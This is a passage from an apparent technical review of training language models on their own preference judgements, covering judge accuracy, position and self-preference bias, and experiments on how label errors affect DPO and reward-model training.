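Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B on the answers that each model had itself labelled correct rather than incorrect. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. With multiple choice, the 7B model's gap closed in one round. The trained models were more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many, so some rare correct answers had disappeared. The 7B model did not have this loss when the researchers filtered its answers with the true solutions, but it did when the 72B model judged them, which suggests that the loss came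 from wrong answers that the judge accepted.

### Is choosing easier than writing?

People often find it easier to recognise a good solution than to produce one, and self-judged training relies on models having a similar advantage. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* by having a model write several answers to a question and then choose the one it judged best. They compared the quality of that answer with the quality of one picked at random. The difference is a generation-verification gap for a filter that keeps a single answer.

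One study tested 14 models on school maths, trivia, truthfulness and open-ended instructions. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's choice among its own answers was not significantly better than a random pick. The two exceptions were on trivia, where Llama-2 70B gained 3.2 points over random and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1. Some models did much worse than random. Llama-2 7B's accuracy on trivia was 37.1% with random picks and 20.2% with its own. Adding more worked examples to the prompt helped a little, but the models' choices were still only slightly better than random picks, or worse.

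Llama-2 70B improved by 2.2 points on GSM8K, which was too little to rule out chance with one choice per question, but the gain may still have been real. Song and colleagues, with 128 answers per question, later measured gaps of 3.4 to 5.7 points for the same model and benchmark. In both studies, stronger models chose somewhat better. The results suggest that models of that generation had a real but small advantage as judges, and that the smallest had almost none.

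### Accuracy on other models' answers

More recent studies mostly test judges on answers that other models wrote. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. The labels in MT-Bench are the preferences of human experts, while those in JudgeBench reflect objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the label. It also gives position bias, for which the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. The bias is how far the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first is from 0.5.

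| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8 | 69.6 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 | 80.4 | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 | 0.004 |

All 21 judges scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench, so a small model looks nearly as good as the best. On JudgeBench, scores ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%, with label error rates of about 36% for Qwen 3 8B and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. If those errors were random, then by Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, training on Qwen's labels would take about 12 times as many pairs as training on clean labels, and training on Claude's would take about 1.2 times as many.

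Within a single model family, the effect of size is steadier. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with reference labels from 17 datasets. Average agreement was 63.8% for Qwen3.5 4B, 66.7% for the 9B model and 70.8% for the 27B model. Some of the remaining disagreement reflects different priorities rather than mistakes. The researchers kept each judge's opinions on qualities such as clarity and detail but used labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each quality. This raised average agreement across 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%.

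*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop for small judges, citing the RewardBench 2 leaderboard for a 41% fall in performance among models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. On this harder benchmark, a judge must find the best of four answers. In the paper's own tests, 13 models of this size found the best answer by pairwise comparison only 19.7% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%.

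Scores below chance are probably due partly to missing verdicts rather than bad judgement alone. One 1-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7%, which is hard to explain unless it usually failed to give a usable verdict. The 512-token limit may also have cut off models that reason at length. In training, a missing verdict removes a pair from the data, whereas a wrong verdict mislabels it. The 41% figure is a relative drop on a four-way choice, not a label error rate.

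All these benchmarks may overstate how accurately a model judges its own answers. The four answers in RewardBench 2 come from a pool of more than 40 models of very different strength, and telling a strong model's answer from a weak one's is easier than ranking two attempts by the same model.

### Answers of nearly equal quality

Two samples from one model often share an approach, facts and much of their wording. Wang, Brahman and colleagues note that this similarity makes them harder to rank. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by replacing wrong trivia answers with answers to unrelated questions, and by multiplying or dividing wrong results in the maths problems by 100. The same models chose better when the wrong answers were easier to spot in this way.

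Sometimes no label is correct. Cao and colleagues describe two home-workout plans that split 19 judges 8 to 11. All 19 agreed that one plan was more specific, and every judge with a stable opinion on insight thought the other plan was more insightful. The judges disagreed about which quality mattered more.

When two answers are close in quality, one wrong label does little harm, because the rejected answer was hardly better. Wrong labels do more harm when something irrelevant, such as length, decides many close pairs in the same direction. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is easier than the task they set, because the judge only has to put the two extremes in the right order.

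### The order of presentation

Qwen 3 8B has a position bias of 0.192, which means it gives one position about 69% of the wins. Leaving ties aside, it must change its verdict on at least 38% of pairs when the answers swap places. If one answer in each of those pairs is better, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so judging each pair once in random order will mislabel half of those pairs on average.

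Larger models tend to be less sensitive to order, but there are many exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a position bias of 0.002, was far less biased than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-5.4-mini. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it covers. Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in the MT-Bench tests by Norman and colleagues. But when it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its choice depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and it favoured the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. Close comparisons are especially sensitive to order, and *DIAL* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this sensitivity varies with the difficulty, the judge and the task.

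Swapping the order of the answers reveals position bias, but repeating the same question does not. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave verdicts with a repeat reliability above 0.95 because they repeated the same bias each time. In self-judging, though, position bias acts like random flipping of the verdicts as long as the order of the answers is random.

### Problems that the judge cannot solve

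A model that cannot work out an answer may also be unable to check one. If it has not learned a fact, for example, reading its own guess does little to help it judge whether the guess is right. Song and colleagues found that filtering answers by a model's own verdicts barely changed accuracy on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering changed that by less than half a percentage point.

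A model may be unable to check answers even when checking is, in principle, much easier than producing them. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku, yet on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained substantially from filtering their answers by their own judgments. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, but changed the accuracy of the 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B versions by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

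How accurately a model judges programs also depends on its ability. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether a program would pass a given test. Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters were right 46%, 74% and 77% of the time. All three were right 89% of the time when checking whether an answer followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. Larger models were again not always better, as Qwen 3 235B judged the programs less accurately than the 30B version.

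Errors of this kind can be systematic. In *RankJudge* (2026), by Tang, Liu and colleagues, judges compared two long conversations, one with a planted flaw, and had to name the type of flaw. The weaker judges kept naming the same type instead of spreading their mistakes across all seven types. Rewriting the prompt for one mid-ranked judge did not make up for its lack of ability.

### Familiar text and self-preference

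Models often favour their own answers over those of other models. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing the share of wins a judge gave itself with the share a panel of three strong models gave it. The judge's own figure was higher by 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct but by only 2.1 for the 14B version, so the larger model looked much fairer.

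Weak judging alone could produce that pattern. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a far stronger model. If the Qwen model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it picked winners at random, it would choose its own answers 50% of the time, 42 percentage points too often, without favouring its own text.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated a judge's preference for its own text from its general unreliability. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. A judge that favours its own text should choose its own bad answer more often than it chooses the substitute. They applied this check to four earlier sets of experiments, and only 51% of the findings stayed statistically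 significant. On average, the judge's general unreliability accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured.

The correction also reverses the trend with size. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The first column of figures shows the average probability that a judge votes for its own inferior answer, and the second shows how far that probability exceeds the figure for the substitute.

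| Judge | Vote for own inferior answer (%) | Excess over substitute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The small models choose their own bad answers about as often as other models' bad answers, while the larger ones make fewer errors overall but prefer their own. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a similar pattern on reading-comprehension questions. Their larger judges were more accurate and less affected by the order of the answers, but their accuracy fell sharply when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3, for example, awarded itself 73% of wins when it deserved 66%.

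None of these figures can serve as a label error rate for self-judged training, because in that setting the judge writes both answers. If a model scores everything it has written higher by the same amount, both scores rise equally, so its preference for its own text over another model's does not affect which answer is chosen.

The causes of self-preference can still matter if they apply more strongly to one answer than to the other. Mahbub and Feng identified two causes. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced the judge's preference for it, so familiar style plays a part. But when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, so that both were in its own style, the preference grew, apparently because the judge now chose the answer whose conclusion it agreed with. Two samples from one model can differ in both style and conclusion. If the model reaches the same wrong result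 in seven attempts out of eight, the one correct answer may look unfamiliar and contradict the model's usual conclusion.

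## Experiments that add label errors on purpose

Several groups have measured how much label errors harm training, which a judge's error rate alone does not show. They took labels they treated as correct, reversed a known share of them, and trained the same model on each version. Everything else stayed fixed, so differences between the trained models come from the added errors.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran the fullest early experiment of this kind. They used T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and fine-tuned one copy to summarise Reddit posts and another to reply helpfully in conversations. As in self-judged training, the model wrote its own training answers. It produced eight per prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward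 model, trained on human preferences, then decided which answer in each pair was better. Gao and colleagues took its verdicts as the truth and corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%, in one of three ways:

- Random errors reverse every label with the same probability.
- "Stochastic" errors depend on how far apart the two answers' scores are. The labeller picks the better answer with probability σ(gap/γ), so it mostly errs on close pairs, and a larger γ means more errors.
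- "Gaussian" errors come from adding a random amount to each answer's score before comparing them. These also fall mostly on close pairs.

They trained the model with DPO on each set of labels, then used the same reward model to compare the trained model's answers to new prompts with the starting model's answers. They repeated each run five to ten times.

The win rate always fell as errors increased, and it fell faster at high error rates. Below an error rate of 30%, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50% it won less than half. The correct labels and the scores both came from the same reward model, so these figures show how well the trained model learned that reward model's preferences, and people might have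 scored the answers differently.

### Why the losses grow near one half

Flipping a fraction e of the labels at random multiplies the training signal by 1 − 2e, so the signal falls linearly as e rises. The win rate falls slowly at first and then quickly because DPO turns that signal into probabilities non-linearly.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and the reward model always prefers the same one. With random flips at rate e, the training data favour the better answer with probability 1 − e, and DPO's best margin is log((1 − e)/e). The margin is β times the change in the log-odds of the better answer, so training multiplies the odds by

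$$\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Gao and colleagues set β to 0.5, which makes the exponent 2.

| Error rate | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the better answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 98.8 |
| 20% | 16 | 94.1 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 69.2 |
| 45% | 1.5 | 59.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 50.0 |

Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% lowers the probability of the better answer by about 5 points here, while raising it from 40% to 50% lowers it by about 19. These probabilities are not win rates, and real prompts have far more than two possible answers, but the curve has much the same shape as the measured one. At low error rates the model strongly prefers the better answer, so the training signal can weaken a good deal before the model's behaviour changes much.

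### How random labels can make a model worse

In this calculation, labels that are wrong half the time leave the model where it started. Yet Gao and colleagues' model got worse.

The likely explanation is that real datasets are finite. The calculation averages over many labels for each pair, but a training set usually has only one. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the model can reduce its loss by memorising arbitrary labels. This changes parameters it also uses for other prompts. The starting model could already write reasonable summaries and replies, and changes with no useful direction are more likely to damage that ability than improve it.

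DPO can also lower the probability of both answers, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, because its loss depends on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1, and training lowers them to 0.3 and 0.01. The loss improves because the rejected answer fell by a larger factor, but 0.19 of the probability has moved to other answers, which may be worse than either. This can happen with correct labels too, but the model also learns something useful from those labels, which can outweigh the damage.

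Gao and colleagues did not test either explanation. Their scoring formula also counts ties as losses, so if the two models sometimes wrote identical answers, even an unchanged model would win slightly less than half the time. Random labels do not always do harm. In the experiment by Hiss and colleagues, DPO on random labels barely changed accuracy on school maths problems.

### Regularisation and filtering

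If the model is memorising wrong labels, making memorisation harder might help. Gao and colleagues tried raising β and increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Raising β generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate on summaries. Increasing dropout lowered it significantly.

The two-answer calculation suggests why raising β is a poor remedy. At 40% error, raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the probability of the better answer from 69% to 60%, because the model also learns less from the correct labels. Hiss and colleagues did turn a loss into a gain by raising β from 0.1 to 5, but their labels came from a self-judge whose errors were probably systematic. The best β may depend on both the starting point and the kind of error.

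Filtering worked better. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs whose two answers had similar scores. A confidence threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but consistently raised the win rate when the errors were stochastic or Gaussian, because those errors are concentrated in pairs with similar scores. It didn't help with random errors, which are equally common whether the scores are similar or not. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse for every kind of error.

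The filter used the uncorrupted reward model to identify close pairs. A self-judging model has only its own scores, and if those are confidently wrong for some answers, the filter keeps the errors and may discard correct labels.

Other methods look for labels that contradict what the model has learned so far. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained a small network to give suspicious pairs less weight while a Llama-2-7B model learned from data with some labels flipped. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct pairs received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. The network was worse at telling them apart with 40% flipped, when the errors do the most damage. The average weights were then 0.56 and 0.41 on summaries, and almost equal on dialogue, at 0.52 and 0.50.

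There is also a limit to what any such method can detect. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a pair with a single label that has a 50% chance of having been flipped. If a sound judge would prefer one answer 73% of the time, even someone who knew that figure would be wrong about whether the label was flipped at least 27% of the time.

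### Whether the type of error matters

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three kinds of error at the same error rate and concluded that the rate matters more than the type, but they tested only a narrow range of types. In all three, the better answer is more likely to be labelled the winner in every pair as long as the overall error rate is below one half. The stochastic and Gaussian labellers make more mistakes on close pairs, but their mistakes don't favour long answers, confident ones or any other feature unrelated to quality.

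A judge that prefers long answers can mislabel most pairs of a certain class, and Gao and colleagues injected no errors of this kind. Their finding therefore gives no reason to expect that training on labels from a self-judge with a 25% error rate will work as well as training on correct labels with 25% flipped at random.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded labels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better", and added "systematic shift noise". Even when they moved every label by one level, accuracy barely changed. But a one-level shift can only turn a slight preference into a tie, not reverse it. The word "systematic" can therefore mislead, because the experiment shows that these reward models tolerate errors about how much better an answer is, which are a much milder problem than a bias towards the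 wrong answer.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to simulating systematic error. Its experiments use a model to predict the chance of a labelling mistake from features of each pair, and flip the label when that chance is high enough. The wrong labels are therefore concentrated in particular kinds of pair. The experiments were meant to test a loss function designed for such errors. For a direct comparison with a self-judge, the features would also need to match the ones that sway that judge.

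### Newer models, and reward models against answering models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, repeated the basic experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random in two existing preference datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. With each dataset, they trained the answering model directly with DPO. They also trained a separate reward model, which they used to choose the best of 20 answers from the unchanged starting model. GPT-5 compared the resulting answers with the starting model's ordinary answers on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives win rates in percent for the standard training methods.

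| Model and task | DPO, 0% flipped | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | Reward model, 0% flipped | Reward model, 20% | Reward model, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen, dialogue | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

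The answering models lost 5 to 9 points when the first 20% of labels were flipped and another 8 to 11 when the next 20% were flipped. All four still beat their starting models with 40% flipped. The real error rates were higher than the percentages in the column headings because the original datasets already contained mistakes. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong at random, flipping 20% would bring the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%. On that assumption, the results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that training still helps at a 45% error rate.

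Wang, Liu and colleagues also concentrated the flips on pairs with similar scores. For Qwen on dialogue, DPO then reached 68.7% and 56.4%, close to the 68.2% and 58.2% with uniform flips. As before, the type of error made little difference, but none of the errors favoured a particular feature of the answers.

Some of the damage comes from the standard DPO loss rather than from the labels alone. With 40% of labels flipped, Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss reached 84.4% for Llama on dialogue, compared with 69.8% for standard DPO. The correction assumes that labels are flipped at random, as they were here.

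The table shows that label errors affect reward models and DPO-trained models differently. On summaries, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the score of Llama's reward model by about 10 points and that of its DPO-trained model by 16. On dialogue, the answers chosen by Qwen's reward model lost to ordinary answers, while DPO on the same labels still produced an improvement. A reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so it can keep working when errors shrink the differences between its scores. In DPO, a smaller margin directly reduces the change in what the model writes.

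Some of the most reassuring results concern judges alone. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare two answers and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known preferences. Its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.5% with clean labels and to 87.2% with 20% of the labels flipped, so the errors did no harm. With 50% flipped, which makes the labels random, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 53.0% within 32 training steps and ended at 49.9%, no better than guessing. The result at 20% is only weak evidence of how an answering model would fare with the same errors.

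### Applying these results to a self-judge

These experiments show how a given rate of injected error affects training, but the rate and pattern of a real self-judge's errors must be measured from its verdicts. If the errors were random, the 21% error rate of Yuan and colleagues' model would lie on the flat part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Small models whose written verdicts are barely better than chance would lie on the steep part, where a few points of judging accuracy could determine whether training helps. The exact figures would depend on the task, β and the amount of data.

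Injected flips are also independent of what the model has learned, while a self-judge's errors come from the same model that wrote the answers. Methods that look for labels contradicting the model are therefore less effective on self-judged labels. When labels come from the model's own probabilities, as in *CREAM*, they never contradict the model at the time of labelling, so these methods initially have nothing to correct.

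Random flips can still serve as a control. A researcher can measure a self-judge's error rate on pairs with known answers, then flip the same share of the correct labels at random. The researcher then trains one copy of the model on the self-judge's labels and another on the randomly flipped labels. If the first copy does clearly worse, the likely cause is which pairs the judge gets wrong, because both sets have the same number of errors.

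## Experiments that change the judge and keep the model fixed

Randomly flipping labels shows how much a given error rate harms training, but it cannot reproduce the mistakes a particular model makes as a judge. Researchers can test the effect of those mistakes more directly by training copies of one model on the same answers and changing only the source of the labels.

The maths experiments by Hiss and colleagues follow this design. After training, their small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, scored between 55% and 76% on GSM8K, depending on the labels and the training method.

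### Ranking answers that are all correct

When a model solves a training question every time, training on correctness teaches it nothing, because there is no wrong answer to contrast with the right ones. Hiss and colleagues wanted to know whether training on differences in quality among correct solutions could still help the model with harder questions. They kept the 2,302 GSM8K training questions on which all eight sampled answers were right, and ranked each set of eight by the model's own comparisons, by those of Qwen3-30B, by token entropy, or at random.

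Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is low when the model is confident, and this ranking puts the answer with the lowest average entropy first. The ranking uses no judging prompt, but it is still a self-supplied label because it comes from the model's own probabilities.

With either judge, an answer's score is its share of wins, so a perfectly consistent judge gives the eight answers scores of 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. DPO ignores how far apart the top and bottom scores are. The whole-ranking method, a weighted version of an earlier loss called RRHF, uses all eight:

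$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\sum_{(a,b)}w_{ab}\,\bigl[q_b-q_a\bigr]_+-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{top}}\mid x),\qquad w_{ab}=\sigma(u_a-u_b)$$

The sum covers every pair in which answer $a$ has a higher score $u$ than answer $b$, and $q$ is an answer's log-probability divided by its length in tokens. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into 0, so the model is penalized only when it gives the lower-scored answer the higher $q$. The last term is the ordinary imitation loss on the top-scored answer. λ sets the balance between the two terms and was 0.1 in the GSM8K runs.

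The factor $w_{ab}$ is meant to give more weight to pairs whose scores are far apart, but win shares can differ by at most 1, so the weight ranges only from 0.54 for neighbours in the ranking to 0.73 for the top and bottom answers. In a test on hard sums, removing this factor changed accuracy by about 0.1 points. Removing the imitation term cut accuracy from 39.8% to 6.7%. The loss has no reference model, so only the imitation term keeps the model close to its starting behaviour.

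### Worse than random labels

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test questions that the trained models answered correctly on a single attempt and at least once in eight attempts. The base model scored 67.83% and 93.25%.

| Source of labels | DPO, one attempt | DPO, eight attempts | Whole ranking, one attempt | Whole ranking, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 75.52 | 94.92 | 70.29 | 93.48 |
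| Token entropy | 71.17 | 94.01 | 70.50 | 93.80 |
| Self-judging | 69.34 | 93.71 | 55.43 | 92.57 |
| Random | 67.74 | 93.56 | 64.57 | 94.09 |

The whole-ranking results are the clearest evidence of systematic error. The model scored 9 points lower when trained on the self-judge's rankings than when trained on random scores. With random scores, the method imitates a randomly chosen correct answer and changes the other probabilities in no consistent direction. If the self-judge had been right on some pairs and guessed on the rest, its labels would have been at least as informative as random ones, and the model should have done no worse. The self-judge's rankings must therefore have repeatedly pushed the model in a direction that harmed its accuracy.

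The rankings support this. The self-judge's rank correlation with Qwen3-30B averaged −0.20 over 2,302 questions. Chance can easily produce such a value on one question with eight answers, but over this many questions the average for unrelated rankings would be within about 0.02 of zero. The correlation was positive on only 28% of questions. Ignoring ties, −0.20 means that the two judges agreed on roughly 43% of pairs, so the label error rate was about 57% by the stronger judge's standard.

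The token-entropy ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with Qwen3-30B's ranking and −0.20 with the self-judge's. These correlations suggest that the small model, when prompted to judge, tended to err by preferring answers it had been less sure of while writing them. Training on those verdicts would make its confident solutions less likely. This fits the finding that the self-judged model, given eight attempts, still answered 92.6% of questions correctly at least once. It had mostly kept the ability to solve them but did so less reliably.

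DPO's 1.5-point accuracy gain with labels from the same judge is harder to explain. If most of the labels were wrong, DPO should have lowered accuracy too. It may have learned very little from them, since the margin between chosen and rejected answers stayed near zero throughout training but grew steadily with Qwen3-30B's labels. Hiss and colleagues also tried several settings and kept the checkpoint that did best on questions with known answers, which favours small gains. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 68.1%, so the self-judge's preferences can account for at most about 1 point of the improvement.

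The comparison also shows that a model can judge its answers poorly and still have useful information about them. Labels based on its token entropy were better than those from its prompted judgements, and producing the entropy labels required no other model.

### Where the self-judge did better

The same judge was more useful on long sums. Hiss and colleagues trained the model on easy sums that it always solved, then tested it on 200 longer ones. With the whole-ranking method, self-judging raised accuracy from 10.6% to 18.8%, compared with 19.7% for Qwen3-30B's labels and 14.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The two judges' rankings on this task had an average correlation of 0.15, which corresponds to agreement on about 55% of pairs. The same method therefore helped where the judges agreed slightly more often than chance and did harm where they agreed less often.

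The easy sums had no random-label run, so some of the 4-point advantage over fine-tuning may not come from the verdicts. Entropy labels scored even higher, at 22.4%. With 200 test questions, the difference of about 1 point between the self-judge and Qwen3-30B is too small to rank them.

A further experiment used sums that the model usually got wrong. DPO treated correct answers as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected, based on the known results. The self-judge only picked which correct answer and which incorrect answer to use. Accuracy reached 34.9%, compared with 29.6% when both were picked at random. The judge's preferences were useful here because its mistakes could not reverse a label.

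On GSM8K, neither judge's labels helped the instruction-tuned version of the model much. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to hard questions raised accuracy only from 84.3% to 85.0%. Entropy labels lowered it to 82.1%, perhaps because instruction tuning had already made the model confident, and making it more confident no longer improved its answers.

### What the experiment cannot separate

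All of these runs start from one small model or its instruction-tuned version. The answers are also unusually close in quality. In the main experiments, both answers in each pair are correct, and the judging prompts cover qualities such as clarity and directness. A model that cannot rank two correct solutions might still recognise a wrong one, so the 57% label error rate on these pairs is weak evidence of how the model would label ordinary preference data.

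The judge saw each pair of answers once, in a single order. A judge that always picked the answer listed first would still produce a clear ranking, with one answer winning all seven comparisons and another losing all seven. If the list order was unrelated to the answers' content, this bias only pulls the correlation towards zero. It cannot explain a value of −0.20, but it may have hidden a stronger disagreement about content.

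The small model does not reliably follow instructions, so Hiss and colleagues showed it worked examples of judging and forced each reply to end with a choice. As a result, every pair received a label, even when the model had no basis for choosing a winner.

Qwen3-30B's judgments serve as the ground truth, but the correct solution that a stronger judge prefers may not be the one that improves the model most in training. On the sums, entropy labels produced a better model than Qwen3-30B's labels did, which gives reason to doubt Qwen3-30B's labels as a standard. The GSM8K test questions have known answers, so the harm measured there does not depend on trusting Qwen3-30B.

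### How closely to tie the model to its starting point

Hiss and colleagues ran DPO on self-judged pairs from the easy sums with five values of β, which sets how closely DPO ties the model to the reference model. The base model solved 10.6% of the test sums in one attempt and 51.5% within eight.

| β | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 26.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 31.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
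| 2 | 12.8 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 53.0 |

Accuracy rises with β throughout, whereas Gao and colleagues found that raising β generally did not offset the label errors they had added. Systematic error in the self-judge could explain the difference, but less convincingly for the sums than for GSM8K, because on the sums the two judges agreed slightly more often than they would by chance.

The answers may matter more. Gao and colleagues' pairs differed in quality and most of the labels were right, so constraining the model also prevented some useful learning. In the easy sums, every rejected answer is a correct solution. If DPO makes those solutions less likely because of nearly random labels, it damages an ability the model already has. The results fit this account, since at a β of 0.1 the model could no longer solve about half of the sums it had previously solved within eight attempts.

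A large β prevents that damage mainly by limiting how much the labels can change the model. In the two-answer calculation from the previous section, with 45% of labels wrong at random, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4 when β is 0.1 but by only 1.04 when β is 5. The best self-judged DPO result was still below ordinary fine-tuning, so the sweep shows how to make a poor judge less harmful but gives little evidence that its verdicts were useful.

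### A self-judge that nearly matched stronger judges

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) obtained a much better result from self-supplied preferences. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write critiques that help a model revise its answers. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer produced five revisions from each critique. A judge compared every revision with the original answer, in both orders. Each critique's score was the average of its ten verdicts, and training raised the probability of critiques that scored well.

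They repeated this with six judges. The table gives each judge's accuracy on RewardBench, the benchmark of pairs with known preferences, and two measures of the trained critic. One is how often GPT-4 preferred the revised answer to the original, with ties counting as half. The other is GPT-4's average mark out of 10 for the revised answers.

| Judge used in training | Judge's accuracy (%) | Revision preferred (%) | Mark for revision |
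|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1 | 83.6 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 86.1 | 84.3 | 6.62 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 84.7 | 6.64 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself | 69.7 | 82.6 | 6.62 |
| PairRM | 54.2 | 77.5 | 6.38 |
| No training | – | 75.8 | 6.33 |

The sixth judge, Skywork-Critic, was 89.3% accurate and produced a critic that scored 6.55. Llama's own preferences produced about four-fifths of the gain in preferred revisions that Qwen2.5-72B's did, and the same average score. Yet Llama was wrong about 30% of the time on RewardBench, more than twice as often as Qwen. PairRM, which was barely better than chance, produced a much smaller gain.

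The scoring method probably explains much of this. Suppose 30% of verdicts are wrong at random. A critique whose revisions are truly better 90% of the time scores 66% on average, and one whose revisions are better 60% of the time scores 54%. The errors bring the scores closer together but leave them in the right order, and averaging ten verdicts reduces the remaining noise. Using both orders also offsets position bias.

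Some systematic errors also cancel, because the training target compares each critique's score with those of the other critiques of the same answer. If the judge favours revised answers because they are longer, and this adds the same amount to all four scores, the bias has no effect on training. A bias that favours the revisions from one kind of critique would still affect training.

Results also seem to depend on what the judge compares. When Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B choose between critiques directly and trained on those choices with DPO, GPT-4 preferred the revised answer 72.9% of the time, below the rate for the untrained critic and almost 10 points below the rate for the critic trained on Llama's own verdicts about revisions. Both the training loss and what the judge compared changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

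This is good evidence that a judge with a 30% error rate can supply useful labels, but the task differs from the usual self-judged loop. Llama was judging revised answers, many of them written by other models, and the training changed how it wrote critiques. GPT-4 also supplied both outcome measures. If Llama and GPT-4 both tend to rate longer or more polished answers higher, that shared bias would look like success on these measures. The comparison of judges does not include accuracy on questions with known answers, where Hiss and colleagues saw the harm.

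### Reliable order without a judge

Another way to avoid a weak judge is to know in advance which answer is likely to be better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from two models of different sizes. They labelled the answer from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as chosen and the one from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as rejected, without comparing the texts.

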